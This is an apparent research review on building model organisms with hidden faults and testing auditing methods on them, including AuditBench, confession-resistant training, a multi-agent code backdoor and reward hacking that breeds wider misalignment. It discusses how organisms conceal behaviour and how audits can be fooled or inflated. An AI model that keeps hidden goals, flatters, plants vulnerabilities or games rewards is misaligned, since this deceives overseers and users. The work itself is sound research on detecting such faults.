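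Arcadia Alignment found that most of the organisms it tested, from AuditBench and elsewhere, followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. Some no longer reasoned properly before answering. In the Defer-To-Users organism built on Qwen, the share of answers with correctly formed reasoning fell from 100% to 56%.

One of AuditBench's authors replied that the team had deliberately trained its organisms without reasoning, because it is harder to train a model to keep a secret when it reasons aloud. For Qwen, the team had written a new conversation format with no place for reasoning, and the author thought this probably explained the damage. The author added that the team had hardly used the Qwen organisms and that all its main results came from the Llama ones.

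This explanation is convincing for the broken reasoning but much less so for the leaks, because a change of format would not by itself lead a model to talk about PRISM-4. The reply does limit what can be concluded from the 15.2% figure, since Arcadia Alignment did not publish a leak rate for the Llama organisms, and a larger model trained on the same documents could leak much less.

Another commenter thought most of the evidence for general damage was weak, because an organism trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow precise instructions less well, and a chat model can be poor at predicting web text without being a bad assistant. They thought the target behaviours were simply more prominent than they should be for testing auditing methods, which matters less for other uses, such as studying emergent misalignment. This seems a fair reading of the benchmark results. A reference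 to PRISM-4 in an answer about a book is harder to excuse, because it is not part of the behaviour the researchers wanted.

In a third reply, a small team of independent researchers said they had found similar leaks in many public organisms outside AuditBench. Their method has the organism complete many short openings, then ranks the completions by how much more likely they are under the organism than under a reference model. Completions that revealed the trained behaviour often ranked in the top 10 or 100, and some repeated training examples word for word. If this holds up, AuditBench's format for Qwen can't be the main cause of the leaks.

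The PRISM-4 leaks result directly from homogeneous documents. Sheshadri and colleagues, not the builder, caused that part of the homogeneity because they chose the names. A different builder with the same instructions would have repeated the names just as often.

### One topic or one author

Nearly all the organisms in these studies learned from data that was uniform in at least two ways. The documents or conversations for each organism shared a topic, and they usually came from the same builder or small group of models. Either kind of uniformity could leave a trace in the organism. If the trace comes from the topic, researchers need to broaden or dilute the data, and changing builders will achieve little. If it comes from the author, using several builders might remove it even when every document covers the same topic.

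The dilution experiments can't separate the effects of uniform topic from those of uniform source, because the added web documents differ from the synthetic ones in both. The causal test has the same limitation, because the training documents on which the loss rose shared both a topic and a source.

Most of the words recovered from the activations are topic words such as "stocks" and "culinary", which any writer on the subject would use. However, the scoring favours such words. The grader judged relevance from a description of the training objective and a list of the most frequent distinctive words in the data, so it would probably have marked a builder's favourite adjective as irrelevant. For one baking organism, the most likely words included "masterful", "art" and "science" as well as "culinary". The claim that cakes bake at 450°F doesn't require any of the first three. They may reflect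 how the builder tended to write about baking, or come from instructions to present the advice as professional practice.

The cat-loving organism is a clearer example of a trace that doesn't come from the topic of the training data. It was trained only on lists of numbers, yet the words recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' next-token predictions instead of their activations, found "kitten", "pet" and "furry" in the same type of organism. The numbers have nothing to do with cats, so the trace must come from the teacher model that produced them. However, it is unusual for a teacher to have a strong preference of its own, and a builder playing a flatterer for a few thousand conversations is only acting out a role. The result shows that an author's traits can leave a readable trace, but not that an ordinary builder's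 habits do.

The bullet points in Wang and colleagues' medical organisms are closer to a trace an ordinary builder might leave. The chat data covered many subjects in a consistent style, which carried over into the organisms' reasoning. Sun and colleagues' two copies of Qwen likewise picked up their builders' styles from answers on many subjects. So a shared style can mark a model even when the topics vary. Neither group looked for the style in activations on unrelated text, where Minder and colleagues found the training topic.

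A shared topic and a shared author may not be enough to produce a trace. Wang and colleagues trained their medical organisms on medical questions written by GPT-5.2. Without added chat data, almost none of the words recovered from the activations were related to the bias. These organisms learned only to choose an answer, whereas the baking organisms had to predict every word of their documents, so the trace may depend on having to reproduce the text. Other possible reasons include the much smaller dataset, with about 2,000 questions for each bias, and the questions without the patient characteristic, for which the organism learned to give the normal answer.

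The traces that Minder and colleagues found more likely come from the topic of the training data than from the builder. The topic accounts for most of the recovered words, and training on a wider range of subjects left weaker traces. How much the builder adds is unknown, partly because the relevance scores would miss most of it.

### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could vary the topic and the builder independently, and train organisms on four kinds of dataset with 40,000 documents each.

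| | One builder | Eight builders |
|---|---|---|
| **One false fact** | 40,000 documents from the same model | 5,000 documents from each model |
| **Ten unrelated false facts** | 4,000 documents per fact | 500 documents per fact from each model |

Four thousand documents per fact is within the range where Slocum and colleagues found that a model starts to act on a false belief. The original model, document length, training settings and universe context for each fact should stay the same throughout. If a new builder also wrote a new universe context, two things would change at once. The researchers should repeat the one-builder datasets with each of the eight models, because a result from only one builder might just reflect that builder being unusually repetitive. At the prices Slocum and colleagues paid, generating the text would be affordable, though some builders would cost more.

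They would then need to measure the two kinds of trace separately. Patchscope with a relevance grader would detect the topic. To detect the author, they could steer each organism on ordinary requests and run the answers through a source classifier trained on the eight builders' writing about other subjects. If the classifier identifies the builder more often from steered answers than from normal ones, the trace contains information about the author.

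If the baking trace is just as strong with eight builders as with one, it comes from the topic. If it weakens when only the builders change, the single builder's habits contributed to it. A trace that appears with ten facts and one builder, but not with ten facts and eight builders, would have to come from the builder. The topic and the builder could also interact. For example, a builder might always present baking as a precise science, which would leave a trace only when both stay the same.

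An easier version of this experiment would use an existing baking organism. Researchers could reset the trace's direction, as Minder and colleagues did, and measure the loss on new documents about baking and about Roman concrete, with documents on each topic from both the original builder and another builder. If the loss rises equally on both builders' baking documents and hardly at all on the concrete ones, the direction represents the topic. If it also rises on the original builder's concrete documents, but not on the other builder's, the direction represents something specific to the original builder.

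A weakness of both versions is that builders from different companies share some habits. Lighthouses kept appearing in Hamilton and Mimno's stories from four companies' models, so eight builders might add only as much variety as two or three independent ones. A Vendi score for each dataset would measure how much variety the extra builders added. A few hundred human-written documents about the same false fact would also help. If the topic alone is responsible, resetting the direction should raise the loss on those documents too.

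## What a narrow set of organisms does to tests of auditing methods

An auditing method that picks up a builder's habits could score well on that builder's organisms without being good at finding faults. This matters because researchers use organisms to learn about other models. A method that finds the fault in most of the organisms should also work on misaligned models that nobody built on purpose, if the organisms resemble those models. The resemblance is hard to check because nobody has a large collection of naturally misaligned models with known hidden faults.

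Shared patterns in the training data weaken this inference in two ways. They can give the auditing method clues that a naturally misaligned model would not have, which makes the score too high. They also make the score less certain than the number of organisms suggests, since the method tends to succeed or fail together on organisms that share the same patterns.

### Audit results on AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools by giving them to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each audit, the agent wrote 25,000 tokens while investigating an organism, then made ten guesses about the organism's hidden behaviour. A language-model judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The team ran 16 audits of each organism with chat access alone, and 16 more with each of twelve additional tools.

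Some tools change only how the agent prompts the organism. Prefilling makes the organism start its answer with words the agent chose, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text. These three tools barely helped until the team added a second Haiku 4.5 to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time, after which they became the three best tools. Success rose from 35.5% with chat alone to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

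White-box tools read or change the organism's activations. They include steering, sparse autoencoders (which split activations into features that people can label) and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words).

How much a tool helped depended heavily on how the organism was trained. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on organisms trained on synthetic documents and trained not to confess using SFT, but 22.2% on those trained on transcripts and trained not to confess using KTO.

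| Organism's training | Text completion with generated prompts | White-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | 86.6% success | 6.7 points better |
| Documents, then KTO | 82.6% success | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts, then SFT | A modest gain over chat alone | About the same |
| Transcripts, then KTO | At most 2.1 points better than chat alone | 3.8 points worse |

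On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone. A researcher who tested text completion only on the document-trained organisms would have thought auditing was nearly solved.

Text completion probably does so well on those organisms because it matches the format of their training. They learned by predicting articles about PRISM-4's behaviour, so they can reveal it by writing more such articles. User sampling can also recover training text. Organisms with the Contextual Optimism behaviour, which give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. These messages led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of a document-trained organism and 14 of 16 audits of a transcript-trained one. A model that had come to favour its developer's staff through ordinary training might not have such messages in its training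 data to reproduce.

The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% is good evidence that the form of the training data affects the test. We can infer little from it about the builder's effect, because all the builders were Claude models and the two kinds of data differ in much more than who wrote them. The documents state the behaviour outright, while the transcripts only show it.

The auditor was also a Claude model. If Claude models tend to generate the same situations for a given fault, the auditor's questions will resemble the organism's training examples, and it will succeed more often than an auditor from another company would. The test scenarios used to check that each organism had learned its behaviour also came from the pipeline that wrote the training transcripts, so an organism that misbehaved only in situations Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to generate would pass. Nobody seems to have measured either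 effect.

The scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues do report that honesty steering, which pushes an organism's activations towards honest answers, often made organisms admit to faults they didn't have. Only 22.3% of audits with this tool succeeded.

### The same fault, built in different ways

In AuditBench, some organisms may be easier to audit because they show their behaviour more strongly. *The Model Organism Lottery*, published in July 2026, controls for this by comparing organisms that learned the same harmless behaviour (false baking advice, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines) in different ways but show it about equally often when triggered.

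The researchers trained 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They used six methods: training on documents, training on transcripts, and DPO, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. In a seventh, "integrated" DPO, they altered or added less than 2.5% of the examples in OLMo's original preference data and repeated that stage of its training, which is closer to how a fault might arise by accident. They adjusted the amount of training until nearly all the organisms with a given behaviour showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's rate.

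They also made 96 "students", each trained on conversations written by one of the organisms or by a model instructed to show the behaviour. The student and its teacher always came from different model families, to avoid subliminal learning. The table shows how often a language model could identify the behaviour from an activation oracle's descriptions.

| How the organism learned its behaviour | Behaviour identified |
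|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| From a transcript-trained teacher | 28.9% |
| From a document-trained teacher | 21.7% |
| From a DPO-trained teacher | 5.6% |

Results from three other white-box methods also varied widely, and the ranking of training methods differed between behaviours. Random variation in training is probably not the reason, because shuffling the data made little difference. However, the researchers had the resources to check this only for the baking behaviour, which was hard to detect anyway.

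The paper suggests that ordinary organisms are easy to read partly because their training data is stylistically unnatural, while a student learns from text in its teacher's normal style. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, the unnatural style of the data matters more than its having a single author, since each student also learned from one model's text and most were still hard to read.

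One comparison used two sources of training data for the submarine behaviour. The first set of organisms learned from existing preference data, in which Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten the preferred answers to mention submarines. For the second set, Gemini 3 Flash generated the prompts and answers from scratch. The traces of training were generally harder to read in the second set.

This is weak evidence against the idea that generated data makes organisms too easy to audit. The experiment used few organisms and did not measure how varied either dataset was. Matching the behaviour rates also required different amounts of training. When training on transcripts with no added data, for example, the researchers used 1,040 examples from the first source and 2,688 from the second, with a learning rate 2.5 times as high for the second. The same Gemini model worked on both datasets, so the comparison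 doesn't show what would happen with another builder.

The paper recommends testing each method on organisms built in many ways, reporting how often they show the behaviour, and including students of DPO-trained organisms as difficult cases that are easy to produce. AuditBench already varies the training method but does not match behaviour rates across its organisms.

### Quality criteria for an organism

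In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should check for damage to the rest of the model as well as for the target behaviour. They propose three criteria and measure the last two against the model the organism was trained from.

| Criterion | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| The organism has the fault | How often it misbehaves when the trigger is present, and how often when it is absent |
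| It has kept its abilities | Scores on general knowledge, questions in its subject, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation |
| Its output is natural | Whether a judge can tell its reasoning on maths problems from the original model's, and how many words recovered from its activations relate to the fault |

They first applied the criteria to 80 organisms from Pando, an existing collection of models that follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These organisms kept 85.7% of the original model's conversation score but only 46.7% of its natural reasoning score. Retraining them with DPO brought both scores much closer to the original model's. The logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, also tended to become more useful on the organisms that regained the most ability.

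The same pattern held in 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, where the correlation between an organism's general knowledge and how well the logit lens revealed its behaviour was 0.76. A badly damaged organism can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. The AuditBench results raise the opposite worry, that organisms can make a tool look better than it is.

Wang and colleagues trained 603 versions of Llama 3.1 8B to make their medical organisms. Of these, 163 learned one of three biases well enough to use: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women regardless of the evidence, treating young patients too aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. An auditing agent based on Gemma 4 investigated each of these 163, with and without white-box tools.

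The results depended on the bias. The agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias. The team also used a related tool, the Jacobian lens, to read words from the organisms' activations. It revealed more of the racial bias in organisms with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in better conversationalists (−0.40). These correlations use different measures of ability, but they suggest that a rule learned from one bias may not hold for another.

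The criteria are useful for rejecting poor organisms, but they are only correlated with audit results, and the paper acknowledges that developers could train organisms to do well on the measures without making them more realistic. The criteria also apply to each organism separately, so a collection like this one, with 163 versions of the same three faults, all learned from one builder's questions, could score perfectly.

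Both papers compare training methods rather than builders. They provide strong evidence that how researchers build an organism affects audit results, but no direct evidence about how much of the effect comes from the model that wrote the data.

### How many separate tests 56 organisms provide

Even if the organisms gave a method no unfair clues, similar organisms would provide less information than varied ones. Suppose that researchers test a method on n organisms, that each result has variance σ², and that any two results have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average result is then

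variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent results, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The correlated results are therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number here is how many independent test results would estimate the average equally well. It differs from the entropy-based effective number used to measure a dataset's diversity.

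If the results for 56 organisms had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size would be 56/(1 + 55 × 0.3), or 3.2. The 0.3 is illustrative, as there appears to be no published estimate.

| Correlation between results | Effective size of 56 organisms | Effective size of 560 organisms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 560 |
| 0.05 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

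The effective size can't exceed 1/ρ, however many organisms researchers add. If the correlation ρ is 0.3, the limit is about 3.3, and training another 504 organisms of the same kind would barely increase the effective size.

Suppose a method finds the fault in 60% of 56 organisms. If the results are independent, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 3.2, it is about 27 points, so the method's success rate on a wider range of organisms could easily be 30% or 90%. Running more audits of each organism doesn't help much, because it averages out random variation in the agent's performance but not the effect of what the organisms have in common.

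Researchers can't estimate the correlation due to a shared builder from a collection with only one builder. If Claude's writing made every organism 20 points easier to audit, the average score would rise but the differences between organisms would stay the same. With several builders, they can estimate ρ as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between builders. If that share were 0.3, 56 organisms split equally among eight builders would have an effective size of 56/(1 + 6 × 0.3), or 20. This assumes the builders' habits are unrelated, which is doubtful given how often models from different companies write the same stories.

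Shared datasets, like shared builders, are a source of correlation between organisms. AuditBench uses each dataset for two organisms, so its 56 organisms come from only 28 datasets. The formula also treats every pair as equally correlated, which is too simple for a collection where only some pairs share a dataset.

The problem is less serious when researchers are only comparing two tools. If shared habits make every organism easier to audit, and by the same amount for both tools, the difference between the tools doesn't change. But if the habits help one tool more than the other, as the document format seems to do for text completion, the comparison is misleading too.

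Errors can also be correlated across studies. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. The risk would look low if the papers were independent, but it could be much higher if all ten relied on the same mistaken assumption, even if all the results were reported accurately.

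They give three sources of such correlation: agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and research that shares assumptions and methods. Some of it is easy to notice, such as when two papers use the same technique, but some may be unknown. They also point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated, so checking pairs is not enough.

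Their argument is theoretical and doesn't discuss builder models. It still applies to organisms, because ten auditing methods tested on the same Claude-written data don't provide ten independent reasons to trust auditing. Bowkis and colleagues also note that experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on a particular organism is to the next model. Experts would still have to make that judgement with a larger collection of organisms.

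### The case for variety and the case for control

Advocates of large, varied collections of organisms compare them to clinical trials. A vaccine trial with thousands of different people is more convincing evidence that the vaccine will work on you than a test on the one person who most resembles you. Similarly, a method that works on hundreds of organisms with different goals, triggers and training is more likely to work on one that researchers didn't anticipate, so no single organism needs to be a perfect copy of a future misaligned model.

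The comparison with a vaccine trial is a good argument for variety, but it overstates how well organisms represent naturally misaligned models. A trial recruits from the population that will receive the vaccine, whereas researchers can't sample from the population of naturally misaligned models. A thousand organisms could all lack something those models have in common, such as a fault that developed gradually over a long period of training. Variety makes such a gap less likely, but researchers still can't calculate how likely it is.

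There are also good reasons to keep organisms alike. *The Model Organism Lottery* could attribute differences to the training method because it held the behaviour and its frequency nearly constant. If the organisms had also differed in builder, topic and base model, the researchers would have needed many more of them to separate the effects. A uniform set is also better for studying how a particular fault works inside a model, because unrelated differences only add noise.

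Uniform organisms are suitable for finding out why an auditing method works on one organism and not on another. They are a poor basis for estimating how often the method will work on models in general, and most problems arise when researchers use a set built for the first purpose to make such estimates. Researchers can do both by varying one thing at a time across several controlled sets, but this takes more training runs.

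### The held-out builder test

In a held-out builder test, researchers develop an auditing method on organisms from one builder and test it on organisms from another. Such a test would show directly whether the method depends on a builder's habits, but no published auditing study appears to have run one.

AuditBench already holds out some behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 organisms, which covered six of the fourteen behaviours and were all trained with SFT not to confess. The other eight behaviours were held out, but their data came from the same Claude models. The KTO organisms were also held out, and the white-box tools did worse on them than chat alone, perhaps partly because the team had chosen settings such as steering strength using only SFT organisms.

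A held-out builder test could reuse most of this design. Researchers would give AuditBench's published prompts to a builder from another company and train new organisms on its data, with the same base model, number of documents and training settings. They would then adjust the training until the two builders' organisms were about equally likely to show each behaviour and about equally likely to confess to it. Otherwise the new organisms might be harder to audit only because their behaviour was weaker.

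The tools' settings must stay fixed once development ends. The researchers would then compare success on five groups.

| Test group | What the result would indicate |
|---|---|
| Original builder, behaviours used in development | The baseline |
| Original builder, new behaviours | A drop means the method is tuned to particular behaviours |
| New builder, behaviours used in development | A drop means the method depends on the original builder's data |
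| New builder, new behaviours | The best estimate of success on unfamiliar organisms |
| Models trained on harmless text from each builder | Reports of a fault are false alarms |

The harmless models are needed because a method could learn to detect traces of Claude's writing in a model and report a fault whenever it finds them. It would then do well on every organism from the original builder, but it would also flag a model trained on Claude's cooking advice. The harmless models should get the same amount of training as the organisms, on text that is just as narrow in subject, so that a method can't distinguish them by their being less specialised.

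Comparing the builders on each behaviour separately makes the test more sensitive, because some behaviours are much easier to find than others. If the two builders' organisms were equally hard to audit, the chance that the success rate would drop for all eight of the new behaviours would be at most 1 in 256. But a single pair of builders could be unusual, so the researchers should repeat the test, holding out each of several builders in turn and developing the method on the others.

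They also have to decide how much the new builder writes. If it keeps Opus 4.1's narratives and key facts and rewrites only the documents, the test covers wording and small details. If it writes the narratives too, the test also covers the forms the behaviour takes and any motives the builder supplies. Running both versions would show which of these features the method relies on. The auditing agent and the judges should come from a company that supplied neither builder.

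A method can pass the test by relying on a habit that both builders share, so one of the held-out sets should ideally contain text written by people, even if that set covers only a few behaviours.

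## Varying the prompts given to the builder

To make a dataset less uniform, researchers can keep the same builder and change what they ask it to write. This is cheaper than paying people to write, and most pipelines already do it to some extent. The techniques range from the most planned, in which researchers split the work into thousands of separate assignments before the builder writes any training text, to the least planned, in which they let the builder write freely and throw away whatever is too similar.

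Varied prompts clearly broaden the formats and situations in a dataset, and there is fairly good evidence that this affects what the organism learns. No published test seems to have measured whether they also broaden the motives. They probably don't, unless researchers write different motives into the prompts.

### Staged expansion

AuditBench uses staged expansion to produce its documents: the builder lists document types and ideas before it writes anything in full. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses the same method on a larger scale. The researchers taught its organism to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises a test, using documents about a fictional family of models that does the same. The builder expanded 11 key facts, with 75 document types each, into 33,000 ideas and then 164,470 documents.

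| What the documents share | How many there are | Documents for each, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Universe context | 1 | 164,470 |
| Key fact | 11 | 15,000 |
| Document type for a given fact | 825 | 200 |
| Idea | 33,000 | 5 |

The lists stop the builder from writing the same news article thousands of times. A request for a single document will usually produce a common type, but a list of 75 types has to include some unusual ones. But the number of distinct document types is probably lower than 825, because each fact had its own list, and blog posts and academic papers likely appear in most of them.

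Staged expansion adds little variety above the level where it starts. If the universe context gives only one reason for the behaviour, all 33,000 ideas start from that reason. To get more motives, researchers could write several universe contexts that give different reasons for the same behaviour, then expand each one separately.

### Attributes and personas

In attribute prompting, researchers choose which features should vary and give the builder a different combination each time. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) used this method to generate training texts for classifiers. The prompts specified features such as length and style as well as the category of text, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate than those trained on texts from simpler prompts.

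Persona prompting varies the character described in the prompt. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024) derived a huge collection of short character descriptions from web text. A builder given the description of a chemist, for example, could write a maths problem that a chemist might pose.

Murthy and colleagues later tested personas and found that they did little to reduce mode collapse. Personas have a further problem in organism data, because they usually describe the user. A nurse and an electrician may ask the assistant for help with quite different things, but the assistant can flatter both for the same reason.

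Varying some attributes also matters more than varying others. Askin crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,100 training prompts for each of the twelve combinations, and near-paraphrases were filtered out. Askin then trained models on misaligned answers from one combination at a time and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks, and it was usually highest when the test used the same task as the training data.

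This suggests that a dataset can cover many topics and still be narrow in a way that affects the organism. Turner and colleagues' three datasets cover medicine, sport and money, but all consist of advice. Adding a fourth topic would probably change the organism less than adding a new task, such as tutoring or summarising. The experiment did not include training on mixtures, so it doesn't establish how much combining several tasks in a dataset would help.

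Conversations can also vary in how they unfold. AuditBench's builder invents a new scenario for each conversation, but every conversation lasts two turns. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) recommends choosing a sequence of moves first and having the model turn it into dialogue. For example, in one sequence for a flattery dataset, the user asks for criticism, the assistant praises the work, the user objects and the assistant gives in. In another, the assistant starts honestly and begins to flatter only when the user sounds hurt.

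The paper does this because the most useful training conversations are often rare or difficult, such as those in which a user gradually discloses something serious, and a model that writes the most likely conversation will seldom produce them. It also warns that prompting with scenarios, like raising the temperature, can increase variety but lower quality.

### Showing the builder its earlier output

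A builder that starts each call afresh repeats its earlier outputs. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for exam questions in 200 separate calls of five questions each. They found that 34% of the questions from the last 50 calls were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50 calls. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging.

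The calls are independent, so the last 50 questions are no more repetitive among themselves than the first 50. Later questions are more likely to match an earlier one only because there are more earlier ones to match. Their description of this as a progressive loss of diversity is therefore misleading.

To prevent repetition, Lingo and Chhajer store an embedding of every accepted idea and reject any new one with a cosine similarity above 0.85 to a stored one. They also rewrite the prompt before each call. It lists the ten most recent ideas and five from overcrowded areas as things to avoid, and gives the number of ideas so far in each category. They rotate among four kinds of instruction, such as designing packaging as an aerospace engineer would or designing packaging that costs nothing to produce. The model also estimates the probability that another model would come up with each idea,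 and the system discards those it puts at 10% or more.

The table gives results for the packaging ideas. The last column gives the number of groups of related ideas that a clustering algorithm found after 200 calls.

| Method | Late near-duplicates | Groups of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls with the same prompt (three runs) | 5.6% on average | 2, 14 and 17 |
| Rejecting near-duplicates (one run) | 0% | 9 |
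| Rewriting the prompt (one run) | 2.8% | 17 |
| Both (one run) | 0% | 19 |
| Both, and discarding obvious ideas (three runs) | 0% | 18, 18 and 17 |

The filter guarantees the scores of zero, because it rejects anything above a similarity of 0.85 and the measure counts anything above 0.85 as a near-duplicate. The number of groups is more informative, and suggests that rewriting the prompt broadens the ideas while the filter only removes repeats. But separate calls reached 17 groups in one run, and when Lingo and Chhajer let the algorithm count smaller groups, separate calls produced more of them than the full method did.

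Asking the model which of its ideas are obvious seems to add little. The filter would have rejected 852 of 1,000 ideas from the separate calls, but the model's estimates were almost unrelated to how typical the ideas were (the correlation with distance from the average idea was −0.065).

The method may be more useful with a more repetitive builder. The filter rejected 30.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's packaging ideas as near-duplicates, compared with 5.7% of GPT-5 mini's. Rewriting the prompts reduced Haiku's rejection rate to 11.0%. Haiku 4.5 also wrote the documents for *Shallow Beliefs*.

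For organism data, the category counts could cover motives, acts and victims instead of subjects. Researchers should fix the list of labels in advance. When Lingo and Chhajer let the model name its own categories, it used 707 different labels for the packaging ideas, so many categories would have looked underrepresented only because they had a new name.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

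Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. A typical prompt is "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The idea is that a model strongly biased towards familiar text will give its most likely joke when asked for one, but five different jokes when asked for five, because a typical list of jokes doesn't repeat the same one. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly, with no extra training.

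*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a second step, in which the user picks one answer from the list at random according to the stated probabilities. Researchers making an organism should probably skip this step and use each answer equally often. If the model lists five motives and gives the first a probability of 60%, following the probabilities would bring back much of the imbalance they wanted to avoid.

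Stating the probabilities may matter less than asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested both on simple questions with many possible answers. The table shows each model's coverage with up to 100 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for all the answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Asks for all the answers, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| System prompt, without probabilities | 83.0% | 76.3% |
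| System prompt from the original method, with probabilities | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Adding probabilities helped Llama with both prompts but made GPT-4o worse with one of them. The plain request for all the answers did better than the original verbalized sampling prompt on both models. These results are for simple questions, so they don't contradict the gains in creative writing. But researchers should compare verbalized sampling with a plain request for a long list before attributing gains to verbalized sampling.

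Both approaches suit the early stages of a pipeline, where there are few choices and each one affects thousands of documents. Asking once for thirty reasons why an assistant might flatter people takes little compute, and a person can read the whole list. Asking for five complete conversations in one reply is less practical, because quality falls when a single call has to produce too much.

### Filtering and resampling

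The least structured method is to discard outputs that are too similar and ask the builder for more. *Shallow Beliefs* combines this with staged expansion by filtering and resampling both the document types and the ideas for diversity. Filtering is best done at these stages because rejecting a repetitive idea wastes much less generation than rejecting every document written from it.

Filtering can only select from what the builder produces. If 1% of a builder's conversations contain a certain motive, researchers must generate about 10,000 to collect 100 that do. A filter that compares general-purpose embeddings could also reject a conversation with a rare motive because it covers a similar subject to an earlier conversation.

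A strict filter can also leave too little data. When Lingo and Chhajer trained a classifier on their exam questions, the usual threshold of 0.85 left 54 training examples, and the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 12.7%. Loosening the threshold to 0.90 left 164 examples and raised the score to 44.9%, so some of the questions rejected at 0.85 were evidently still useful. Losing examples this way matters less for an organism with 40,000 documents, but it could matter for one with a few hundred demonstrations of a rare act.

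### What variety changes in the trained model

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety most directly. They kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts made little difference on direct questions about the implanted fact but greatly improved performance on indirect tests. In one such test, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F has to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which requires inferring that hotter ovens may wear out sooner.

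This is good evidence that variety helps an organism apply what it has learned, but part of the gain could come from the document format. The single-prompt training data consisted of paraphrases of the universe context instead of documents, and Slocum and colleagues found in another experiment that documents worked better than plain expository text. The result also concerns false beliefs, and it is less certain that variety has the same effect on behaviour learned from conversations.

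The number of different examples matters too, though less consistently. Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training constant but repeated a smaller set of documents. This had little effect on the model's belief when the false fact was plausible. For one implausible fact, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 reduced belief on open questions from 80% to 50%.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with models trained on insecure code in *Emergent Misalignment*, the paper that first described the effect. They trained some models on the full dataset of 6,000 examples and others on as few as 500, repeating the smaller sets to keep the number of training steps the same. The models trained on fewer distinct examples were less misaligned.

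In both experiments, the smaller sets came from the same kind of data as the larger ones. The results are evidence against repeating a small dataset many times, but they don't show what happens when researchers add new kinds of examples.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) comes closer to that question. Wang and Mannby trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write secure code when it appears to be working alone and to add a vulnerability when it appears to be part of a group of AI agents. They trained one organism on nine types of signal indicating that other agents were involved, such as a request from another agent or a shared workspace, and a second on only three. They then tested both on five new types, including conversations between agents in the logs and code changes written by a bot.

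| Training data | Vulnerable code with new signals | Vulnerable code when working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three types of signal | 18.5% | 0% |
| Nine types of signal | 97.6% | 0% |

The broadly trained organism seems to have learned the general idea of working with other agents rather than just reacting to certain words, since it wrote secure code when the prompt used multi-agent vocabulary but described a single agent. However, Wang and Mannby acknowledge that the broader dataset also had more examples, and their experiment cannot separate the effects of breadth and size. A fairer comparison would give the narrow organism as many examples by combining its three signals with more coding tasks.

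Dataset size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since more examples of the same three signals would still do little to train the model to react to a fourth. But this is a guess until someone runs the comparison. The study provides evidence about how varied data affects an organism, but it doesn't test whether a builder can provide that data, because the researchers chose the signals themselves.

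*Shallow Beliefs* shows that an organism trained on varied documents can still fail. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways. In the experiments, a prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this other misalignment. The researchers wanted to know whether documents saying the same thing would work as well.

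After training on about 56,000 such documents, Llama 3.3 70B approved of reward hacking in direct questions, indirect tests and debates, so the belief seemed well established. But after learning to hack its coding tests, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

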